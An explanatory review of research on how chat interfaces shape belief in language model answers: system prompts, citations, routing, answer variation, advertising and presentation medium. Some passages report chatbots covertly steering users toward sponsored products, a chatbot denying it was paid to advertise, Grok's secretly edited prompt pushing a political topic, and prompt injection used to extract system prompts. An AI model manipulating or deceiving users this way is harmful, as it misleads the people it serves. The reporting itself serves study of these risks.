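# How chat interfaces change what people see and believe of language model answers

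## How can an interface distort an answer without changing its facts?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one through a chat interface, a web page or app with a box for typing questions and a scrolling column of replies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026).

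A chat interface shapes an answer as well as displaying it, because its designers choose the instructions sent to the model with the question and how the reply looks. Researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction study how these choices affect belief. They focus on presentation cues, which are features of an answer's display, such as layout, tone, a confidence phrase, a source link or a label, that can affect belief apart from the information itself. A cue can make people believe answers more without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones, so researchers have to measure both effects.

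### From the text box to the screen

Suppose an employee asks a company's chat assistant how many days a week they may work from home. OpenAI's developer guide *Citation formatting* uses an employee handbook as its sample document. One line allows remote work up to three days a week, a second requires a manager's approval for more, and a third mentions exceptions for approved accommodations.

Wang and colleagues divide a question's route through a chat product into nine layers and compare it with the route through an API, which lets a developer's program send text directly to a model and get raw text back. The user's subscription tier, or a trial that the company is running on some accounts, may determine which version of the model receives the question. The product then attaches saved preferences, earlier turns of the conversation and a system prompt to the question. The system prompt is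 a set of instructions that the operator gives the model before the conversation and that the user usually does not see.

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, publishes some of the text it adds to users' chats. Its *System Prompts* page includes the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, with instructions to use a warm tone, keep formatting to a minimum and disclose caveats briefly. The published text is probably incomplete. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) questioned a later model, Fable 5.1, which described additional blocks of instructions on memory, web search and citations. A model's account of its own input is weaker evidence than a document would be.

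Retrieval comes next. OpenAI's *Web search* guide describes a tool that lets the model either search or answer without searching. If it searches, a developer's setting of low, medium or high controls how much of the retrieved material the model receives. At the low setting, the handbook's line about exceptions could be left out before the model starts its answer.

The model then produces its reply in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and chat products commonly show them as they arrive. At this stage the reply is plain text. A notation called Markdown marks bold type with asterisks on either side of a phrase, and a heading with a hash sign at the start of the line. A citation is a short code that identifies a retrieved document.

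The product's software turns these marks into what the reader sees, such as headings and bold type. OpenAI advises developers to convert the citation codes into links or delete them before the answer appears. The link data can also come separately from the text. OpenAI's search tool returns the text with a list of annotations, each holding a web address, a title and the positions in the text where the citation begins and ends. When Parallel, a company with an API for web research, streams an answer, it sends each citation as a separate event after the text it belongs to, so a reader could finish a sentence before its source link appears.

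Finally, the interface adds the speech bubble, the assistant's name and icon, and any fixed label, such as a warning that the assistant can make mistakes. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) also includes the word "I" and the impression of a single confident speaker in this layer. The employee then sees one friendly sentence, with "three days a week" in bold and a small link to the handbook.

### Lost information and empty cues

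That sentence is true, but it leaves out two of the handbook's three lines, so an employee who needs a fourth day at home will not learn that a manager can approve it. Removing or adding information between the source and the screen is one way an interface can distort an answer. Source lists also leave things out, as OpenAI notes that the model often consults more pages than it cites. Additions can be large. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to delusional thinking, ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API.

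Researchers can detect lost or added information by comparing the texts, without asking readers. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts through both routes, stripped the formatting from the replies and graded the remaining text. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower, on average, through the chat interfaces. Bold type and chat bubbles cannot explain this gap because they were absent from the graded text. A difference in model versions might explain it, since outsiders cannot confirm that both routes lead to exactly the same model.

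An interface can also distort how much readers believe an answer, without changing its text, through cues that carry no information about whether it is correct. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) calls these "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues" and gives a polished design and a link to an external site as examples. It explains their effect with dual-process theories from psychology, which hold that people judge a message either by thinking through its content or by applying a rule of thumb to its surface features, and that they use the rule of thumb when they lack the motivation or ability to think the content through. The paper cites an older survey of 2,500 web users, who mentioned a site's "design look" more often than any other feature when explaining why they trusted it. Chat answers leave a lot of room for such shortcuts because, as *Hallucinations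 in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) observes, false answers can be as fluent and confident as correct ones.

The phrase "no information" has an exact meaning here. A cue is uninformative if it appears on correct answers exactly as often as on wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes this precise:

odds of being correct, given the cue = odds before × (share of correct answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

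Suppose two chat products each get 80 of 100 answers right, so the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1. The first shows source links on 60% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A link there is no evidence that an answer is correct, and it can mislead readers who trust the answer more because of it. The second shows links on 90% of its correct answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Because links are twice as common on its correct answers, a link raises the odds to 8 to 1 and justifies about 89% confidence in the answer.

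When researchers assign links at random, correct and incorrect answers are equally likely to have them, but participants bring habits from products where links may be more common on correct answers. A rise in belief shows that links influence participants, but how much harm that influence does outside the laboratory depends on how well links track correctness there. Liao and Sundar include a similar idea in their definition of a "warranted" cue, which must be truthful, reflect some real quality of the system and lead users to well-calibrated trust. A genuine link to a relevant page meets the first two requirements but fails the third if readers treat its presence as proof.

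It also matters whether a cue comes from the model or the product. The model writes the tone, lists, bold type and confidence phrases into its text, although the operator steers them through the system prompt. The product adds the chat bubble, the icon and the warning that is always on screen. For source links, the model places a code in the text and the software displays it as a link.

Operators know that layout affects tone as well as organising information. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares two successive sets of instructions. The newer one tells Claude to avoid formatting in friendly or emotional chats because it "lends a more formal and professional tone". Breunig also blames the older rule against bullet points for some of the earlier model's bad writing, which packed short, curt points into dense paragraphs. That is one writer's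 impression, but it points to a difficulty for researchers. They can switch a warning label on and off without changing the text of an answer, but asking a model for a warmer tone or fewer lists produces a new text, so they have to check that the facts are unchanged.

### Trust, reliance and telling right from wrong

Trust is how far a person feels or says an answer or a system can be believed, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is accepting the answer, acting on it, or changing an earlier answer to match it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that people sometimes rely on systems they distrust because they have no alternative, and sometimes report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. In *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that matched claims to evidence in scholarly papers lowered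 participants' trust in the model but did not significantly change their reliance on it. The study had only 26 participants, so it could have missed a modest change in reliance.

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one. The rate at which people agree with a system does not measure either one. A person who accepts everything from a very accurate system will look sensible until it fails. People may also accept a wrong answer that they would have reached without help, in which case the system did not mislead them.

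In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review, participants answered alone, saw the AI's advice, and then decided whether to revise their answer. This order shows whether the advice changed an answer or merely matched it. Researchers can then measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

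Two more terms describe the quality of a reader's or a model's confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. If a reader is 80% confident in each of 100 answers and 80 of them are correct, the reader has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because they know the average error rate but not which answers are wrong.

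AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects studies in which models' own confidence scores mostly reach between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The same paper gives an example in which a model would have to discard more than half of its valid answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Even an interface that displayed the model's confidence faithfully would therefore leave readers with errors that look like correct answers.

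Readers can judge an answer's reliability less accurately than the model's confidence scores would allow. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses the terms "calibration gap" and "discrimination gap" for the difference between a model's internal confidence and the confidence people form from its words.

Research on automation uses "calibrated" in a related but different sense. As *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) explains, trust in this sense is calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers typically make the system more or less trustworthy and check whether people's reliance on it changes to match. Studies of presentation instead keep the quality of the answers the same, change the display, and check whether people's beliefs change.

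In the basic test, researchers prepare a fixed set of answers, some correct and some wrong, and randomly assign each participant or each answer to a presentation. They then record belief or acceptance separately for correct and wrong answers. If a cue raises acceptance of both by the same amount, it has made readers more willing to accept answers. If it raises acceptance of correct answers and lowers acceptance of wrong ones, it has helped readers tell them apart. Researchers can measure this effect by subtracting the change for wrong answers from the change for correct ones. The difference is zero when a cue only makes readers more willing to accept answers.

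Researchers who study misinformation have proposed a similar design. A campaign against false news can appear to succeed by making people doubt everything, so Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring how well people tell true content from false. Logs of real conversations cannot replace the test because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, they record what users type next but not most of their private beliefs or later decisions. The logs do capture the mixture of cues that people meet in ordinary use, which the test removes.

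### One hundred answers

A small calculation shows why the split between correct and wrong answers matters. A reader accepts or rejects each of 100 answers, and a decision is right if the reader accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one.

| Correct answers in 100 | Presentation | Accepts correct | Accepts wrong | Right decisions | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Plain | 70% | 70% | 62 | 14 |
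| 80 | Uninformative cue | 85% | 85% | 71 | 17 |
| 80 | Informative cue | 85% | 40% | 80 | 8 |
| 40 | Plain | 70% | 70% | 46 | 42 |
| 40 | Uninformative cue | 85% | 85% | 43 | 51 |

With the plain display, when 80 answers are correct and 20 are wrong, the reader accepts 56 correct answers and 14 wrong ones and rejects the other 6 wrong ones, for a total of 62 right decisions. The uninformative cue, such as a more polished layout, raises acceptance to 85% for correct and wrong answers alike. The reader now makes 71 right decisions, despite having learned nothing about any single answer and accepting 17 wrong ones. An experiment that scored only the accuracy of final decisions would make the layout look helpful.

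With the informative cue, a reader makes 80 right decisions and accepts only 8 errors. A reader who accepted every answer without reading it would also make 80 right decisions, but would accept all 20 errors. Counting right decisions therefore doesn't distinguish the two readers, but AUROC does. Treating acceptance as a two-level confidence score gives an AUROC of 0.725 for the first reader and 0.5 for the second.

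When only 40 answers are correct, the polished layout does damage. Right decisions fall from 46 to 43 and accepted errors climb from 42 to 51. The general rule is short. If a share *p* of answers is correct and the reader accepts a share *a* of both kinds, the number of right decisions is

100 × [*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

and each extra percentage point of acceptance changes it by 2*p* − 1. At *p* = 0.8 that is a gain of 0.6 per point, or 9 decisions for the 15 points in the table. At *p* = 0.4 it is a loss of 0.2 per point, or 3 decisions. The balance tips at one half, so the harm of an uninformative cue depends on how often the model is right.

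The same product can score well on one test and poorly on another. In spring 2026, Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through its chat interface. It scored 93% on a selection from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 41% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across many fields. On some of the remaining 59% of AA-Omniscience questions, the model may have said it didn't know, which gives readers no false answer to believe, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted could be higher than 41%. Still, the interface looks the same for easy and hard questions, and readers often cannot tell which kind they have asked.

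*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) divides such losses into those from following the AI too much or too little and those from following it on the wrong occasions. In a simplified version of this accounting, the reader in the first row makes 38 wrong decisions. Someone who also accepted 70 answers, but chose them perfectly, would accept 70 correct ones, reject all 20 wrong ones and make only 10 mistakes. So 10 of the reader's 38 mistakes come from accepting too few answers, and the other 28 come from failing to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The actual framework uses a less demanding benchmark, the best decisions possible with the information available, and counts reliance only where the person and the AI disagree.

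Guo and colleagues also argue for weighting mistakes by the harm they do, which changes how accurate a model must be for the polished layout to help readers. When 80 of 100 answers are correct, the layout leads the reader to accept 12 more correct answers and 3 more errors. If accepting an error does four times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer, as it might with a drug dose, the benefit and harm cancel out. If it does ten times as much harm, the layout leaves readers worse off even at this accuracy.

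## What does the chat window leave out?

The readers in these examples had to judge each answer from what was on the screen, and product designers leave a lot out. Besides source links and the model's reasoning, a chat window can hide other answers the model could have given, the operator's instructions, the model's version and the commercial arrangements behind an ad. There are good reasons to hide some of this, since few people want to read ten replies and several pages of instructions to find out how many days they may work from home.

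### One answer out of many

The software that runs a language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose a model gives answer A in 60% of runs and answer B in 40%. A user who asks once sees one fluent reply, and if it is A, the screen looks the same as it would if the model gave A every time.

Asking again doesn't always reveal the split. A user who asks twice has a 52% chance (0.6² + 0.4²) of seeing the same answer both times, and one who asks three times has a 28% chance (0.6³ + 0.4³) of seeing the same answer every time. The 60% also doesn't mean that A has a 60% chance of being right, because a model can give the same wrong answer more often than the correct one.

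Answers from real chat products vary more for some questions than for others. Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026), in *Ask Again*, sent 200 prompts that each called for a list to the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for Germany and for the United States. Two replies to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time, and one prompt about board games produced 105 different items over 50 runs. Objective questions gave steadier lists than matters of taste. Products can also differ from each other even when each one answers consistently. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity named the same three other sports every time.

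Other researchers found less variation. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), researchers asked models 270 questions ten times each and counted a question as consistently answered if the replies were more likely to support each other than not. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of the questions consistently, and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2% consistently. Yet two of Claude's replies about HTTPS, the protocol behind the padlock in a browser, contradicted each other on whether it guarantees anything beyond encryption, and both received high marks for quality. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) also reports highly consistent answers when researchers asked 15 questions about bird flu 30 times in each of six wordings. They compared the overall meaning of the replies, which could miss a change in a single fact.

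Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem because a changed answer is easy to see. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) gave the same OpenAI model 401 such questions on social bias and safety through ChatGPT and the API. The model's answers differed across three runs on up to 21% of the questions, depending on the setting.

Seeing this hidden variation could help readers spot errors, because some models are less accurate when their runs differ. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), researchers ran four models repeatedly on the same tasks and compared the steps they took. On easy tasks, Gemini 3 Pro was 16.5 percentage points more accurate when its runs were consistent, and GPT-5 was 6.8 points more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no such gap, since it got more than 90% of the easy tasks right either way.

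### Showing people the disagreement

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how readers respond to conflicting answers. They asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. The researchers had taken a correct passage (naming the United Kingdom) and a wrong one (naming Germany) from ChatGPT, edited them to have matching details, and paraphrased each. After reading, participants answered three comprehension questions and rated the AI's ability.

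Contradictory passages lowered the AI's rating by 0.16 standard deviations and raised comprehension by 0.13. The two groups' average comprehension scores were similar, and the benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct. Two conflicting passages improved comprehension, but three had no significant effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that a manageable conflict makes people read more carefully. With three passages, some participants seem to have relied instead on whichever answer appeared most often. One felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

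The experiment also recorded how many people abandoned their first answer when the AI's majority answer was different. Adding up the groups gives these totals:

| Passages shown | Switched to a correct AI answer | Switched to a wrong AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| One, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone followed them, including people who had known the right answer beforehand. A dissenting passage reduced switching by 24 percentage points when the majority was right and 26 points when it was wrong. That 2-point difference is smaller than the 6 points that one person represents in the smallest group. So disagreement made people more cautious about the AI, but there is no clear sign that it helped them work out which answer to reject. The experiment also used only one question,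 which most people could not answer unaided.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, went further and displayed ten GPT-4 replies at once. They found no significant effect on trust or on how human the system seemed, though with 19 participants they could have missed a moderate one. In interviews, several people said they used agreement between replies as a check. One said that if the main answer were always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". That is risky because replies can agree on a wrong answer. For one of the study's logic puzzles, about who has an elder brother, eight of the ten replies printed in the paper opened with the wrong person. Disagreement didn't always lower trust, and one participant took the variety as a sign that the model knew a lot.

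A reader can notice contradictions within a single reply without asking the question twice. In the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such contradictions. Participants in a follow-up, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), relied less on contradictory replies than on consistent ones, but still relied on them 62% of the time.

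The case for a single reply is therefore stronger than it first looks. Extra replies take time to read, and they add little on questions where the model nearly always gives the same answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the gain in comprehension had disappeared by the third passage.

### Hidden instructions

Asking the same question ten times will not reveal a bias that the operator's instructions put into every reply. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting unprompted replies about "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt on 14 May without authorisation. According to the company's statement, quoted by IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke internal policies.

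Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had got around xAI's review process. The company promised a stricter review and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI's statement came on 16 May, two days after the change. It was the second such incident that year. In February, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources.

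People noticed because Grok brought up South Africa when nobody had asked about it. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked like ordinary answers, and users would have had nothing to compare them with.

xAI then posted Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it would go on publishing them. According to a news report from the time, *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were "two of the only major AI companies" found to have made their prompts public. That check dates from May 2025, and other companies may have followed. Anthropic was still publishing Claude's prompts in 2026, although probably not in full.

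Operators have a security reason to keep the prompt secret, since someone who knows the exact rules can write messages that get around them. But prompts are hard to keep secret. People have extracted them through prompt injection, which means writing a message that overrides a chatbot's instructions. That is how the public learned that Microsoft had told its Bing chatbot not to reveal its internal name, Sydney. A better reason to leave the prompt out of the chat window is to keep the window short, and operators can do that while publishing the prompt on a separate page. Outsiders can then check the prompt for slanted instructions, but they have to trust that the posted text matches what the model receives. They would see an unauthorised edit like the one in May only if the public copy changed along with the live one.

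### Which model answered

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, a program that chooses which version of the model answers each question. VentureBeat listed four versions: regular, mini, nano and pro, with an optional "thinking" mode for harder problems. AINews explained that the router was meant to spare people a long menu of models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disliked.

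GPT-5's router failed on launch day. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman wrote that the "autoswitcher" broke for "a chunk of the day", so "GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Some users had already complained on Reddit that the new model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o. They were right about the answers they were getting, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was a broken router or a weak model. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering and easier to turn on the thinking mode by hand. Plus subscribers could also go back to GPT-4o. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, still suggested that routing might be the future of AI.

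Even a router that works well takes information away from users if it hides which model answered. Suppose it sends 50 of 100 questions to a model that is right 90% of the time and 50 to one that is right 70% of the time. Users get 80 correct answers, but without knowing which model replied, they can only be 80% confident in every answer, which doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If the screen named the model, they could be 90% confident in half of the answers and 70% confident in the rest, and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to about 0.66. A small label would be enough, so the model menu could stay hidden.

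Whether a model searches the web can matter as much as which model is used. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to 8 points on the bias and safety questions that Encarnación and colleagues used. Search may well help more with questions about recent facts, which these tests did not cover.

### Advertising in and around answers

ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. The first format showed a company's name, logo and link in a section marked "sponsored" beneath the chat, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In October OpenAI announced a second format, which shows pictures of products while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, described it as advertising in the processing time between prompts. Subscribers to the Plus and Pro plans see no ads.

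ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI argues in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that the ads help pay for a free version.

The conversation influences which ads ChatGPT shows, although OpenAI says the ads do not influence its answers. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns, runs an auction among advertisers and places the winning ad. The user sees the ad's label and the product, but not this process.

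Researchers have mostly studied a more intrusive design, in which the model writes the promotion into its answer. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a copy of ChatGPT's interface and gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. About half of the people shown labelled ads didn't notice the label, and only four clicked on it to learn more. When the interface used GPT-4o, people rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Others asked the chatbot whether it was advertising, and one complained that it had denied being paid to do so.

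Ratings cannot show whether such ads change what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

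| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

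The detection score is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Switching from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself. The large increase came when the model argued for the sponsored books. Telling the model to hide its aim made it less persuasive, but it still persuaded far more people than placement did, and fewer of them noticed.

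ChatGPT's current ads are separate from the answer, so the 61% figure doesn't describe them. The second row is closer to those ads, although its books had no label and appeared among the chatbot's own recommendations. The second and third rows differ by a few lines in a hidden prompt, so users have to rely on the operator to tell them which version they are getting.

Labels and a warning lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not a significant effect. The standard errors in the paper are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1, so a modest benefit is possible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosure worked in conversations about public policy. Researchers told some participants beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, and this reduced its effect. People may defend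 a political opinion more readily than a preference between books they haven't read. The content of the disclosure probably matters too. In the same experiment, 98% of the people who saw no label already knew they were talking to an AI, so a label stating only that would have given them almost no new information.

### When leaving something out is deceptive

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads people into choices they did not intend. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) list 37 that could apply to chatbots in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group. According to the abstract published by the Social Science Research Council, they started with hundreds of patterns documented in other technologies and kept those that were possible and relevant in a chatbot. This method can't measure how often real chatbots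 use these patterns.

On this definition, leaving out a detail is not deceptive in itself. Showing one reply instead of ten gives the user less to read and doesn't push them towards any particular answer. Routing is harder to classify, because the operator saves money whenever a cheaper model replies, and the user can't see when that happens. A paid recommendation that looks like impartial advice fits the definition best, since it steers the user's choice and hides the reason.

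To check whether people had been steered against their wishes, Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of their book, once before and once after revealing which titles were sponsored. Between 30% and 39% kept the book at first. After the reveal, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had used a persuading chatbot, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book, but barely changed in the search group. The drop was just as large among people who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout.

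## Is the same text more believable in a chat window than on a static page?

Designers' choice of medium can change what people believe, even when the interface hides nothing and carries no ads. The same paragraph can be shown in a chat window, read aloud through a speaker or published on an encyclopedia page. Researchers have tested the effect by presenting the same text in several media and asking people how credible it is. Some found that chat makes a text more believable, and others found no difference. Much of the disagreement seems to come from whether the texts contained errors and whether people watched the text appear.

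### One text in three media

Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. They ran two experiments with a total of 1,222 people in Britain, using short answers to general-knowledge questions, such as what appendicitis is and how many people died on the Titanic. Each participant got the answers in only one format, either screenshots of Wikipedia, recordings of ChatGPT typing, or videos of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, speaking.

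Half of the answers each person received were accurate. The other half contained two to four errors, some of which a reader could catch without knowing the subject. For instance, the faulty answer about meeting a wolf advised making loud noises to avoid being noticed. The content was otherwise the same in every medium. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was.

In the first experiment, with 556 people and six answers each, presentation had a partial eta squared of 0.11 and accuracy had one of 0.22. This statistic measures how much of the variation in ratings goes with a given factor:

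partial eta squared = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

Once the other factors in the experiment are set aside, the medium accounts for 11% of the remaining variation. This doesn't mean people believed ChatGPT 11% more. The 0.22 for accuracy also doesn't mean that accuracy mattered exactly twice as much as the medium, because the two effects were measured differently. Everyone rated both accurate and faulty answers, so the researchers could allow for some people being stricter raters when they measured the effect of accuracy. They couldn't do this for the medium, because each person saw only one.

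Presentation and accuracy also interacted (partial eta squared = 0.03), meaning that errors lowered the ratings by different amounts in different media. This effect is the smallest of the three but the most important for readers, because it concerns how well people tell accurate answers from faulty ones. Participants did this less well when Alexa spoke the answers than when they read them in either text version. The ChatGPT and Wikipedia groups did not differ significantly.

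The second experiment had 666 people, who each saw four answers. The effects were smaller, at 0.03 for presentation, 0.06 for accuracy and 0.02 for the interaction. This time, people were significantly worse at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones in the ChatGPT-style format than on the encyclopedia page. If the two formats worked equally well, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time. Anderl and colleagues conclude that both conversational media make errors harder to notice. They found this twice for speech but only once for typed chat, so the conclusion about typed chat is less secure.

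Participants also rated how much they trusted each kind of source in general, and encyclopedias ranked first in both experiments. Yet they found the actual answers less credible on the encyclopedia page. These results conflict less than they seem to, because half of the answers contained errors and the differences between media came largely from how people rated those answers. A reader who trusts Wikipedia should still rate an article lower after noticing a contradiction in it. Asking people in surveys whether they trust chatbots could therefore give a misleading picture of how readily they believe a particular reply.

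### False health claims in still images

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Polish researchers Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) found a similar pattern without moving text. They showed 405 people four short health texts as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. Two texts were true, including one explaining that vitamin C does not prevent infections. The two false texts claimed that drinking one's own urine is a therapy and that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5.

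| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.4 | 0.62 |

The format made no significant difference to ratings of the true texts, but it raised ratings of the false ones by 0.39 points in the ChatGPT version and 0.66 in the forum version. The last column gives a rough estimate of how often one reader's average rating for the true texts would exceed another reader's average for the false ones. It is calculated from the published averages and their spread, assuming that ratings follow a bell curve. By that estimate, readers' advantage over chance falls by almost half from the article to the chat.

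The experiment had only two false texts, and most participants were women recruited through a university. The formats also differed in more than whether they were conversational, since the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the forum post had a username that hinted at health expertise. Frequent users of language models rated the chat version about the same as people who rarely used them, so familiarity did not seem to protect people.

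### Errors and movement

In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?*, Huschens, Briesch and colleagues (2023) found no effect of layout. They showed 606 people four texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, as images in a ChatGPT layout, a Wikipedia layout or plain text. Median ratings of trustworthiness were 4.25 out of 5 in all three, and ratings of competence were almost identical. People took about as long to read each version and made about as many mistakes on comprehension questions. Half of the texts came from Wikipedia and half from ChatGPT, and participants found ChatGPT's clearer and more engaging, though no more trustworthy.

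With 606 people, Huschens and colleagues could expect to detect even a small difference. But they had checked the texts and found no major errors, so their result cannot show whether a chat layout hides mistakes. The ratings were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room for any layout to raise them. And each text came with two comprehension questions, which may have led everyone to read more carefully than usual.

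Accurate text can seem more objective when it unfolds as a chat than when it appears all at once. In *AI talking science* (Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 1,059 people in Germany read accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot called ChatAI or from a professor answering questions online. Some people saw the chat unfold gradually with typing indicators, and others saw everything at once under headings. The unfolding chat seemed more objective for both sources, although the researchers had expected it to seem less objective because it feels more human.

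Readers also rated the unfolding version more credible than the static one, at 5.37 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale, according to the supplement to *AI Talking Science*. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation. The way the text appeared mattered about as much as its supposed author, since text attributed to the professor scored 5.38 and text attributed to the chatbot scored 4.96. Since all the information was correct, the experiment could not test whether readers became worse at noticing errors.

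The four sets of results line up once they are sorted by movement and errors:

| Experiment | Chat text appears gradually | Some texts are false | Effect of the chat version on belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderl and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Higher, mostly for faulty answers |
| Greussing and colleagues | Yes | No | Higher |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | No | Yes | Higher for false texts only |
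| Huschens and colleagues | No | No | No difference found |

The only team to find no difference used still images and correct texts. The Polish experiment, which also used still images, got the same result for its true texts. These results suggest that watching a text appear makes people believe it more, even when it is correct, and that, separately, a chat layout makes people less critical of false text, even when nothing moves. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differed in country, topic and questions. A direct test would vary the layout and the movement separately, with both true and false answers.

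Another null result is not evidence about chat windows, though it is easy to misread that way. *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model more than…* (2024), a study from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked 199 Americans three obscure questions, such as who wrote the *Codex Seraphinianus*, an illustrated encyclopedia of an imaginary world. An "AI-assistant" recommended an answer. Half of the participants read a recommendation written by ChatGPT, and the others read a Google featured snippet, an extract that Google's AI selects from a website. Participants gained five cents for a correct answer and lost five for a wrong one, and they could decline to answer, so the experiment measured reliance as well as trust.

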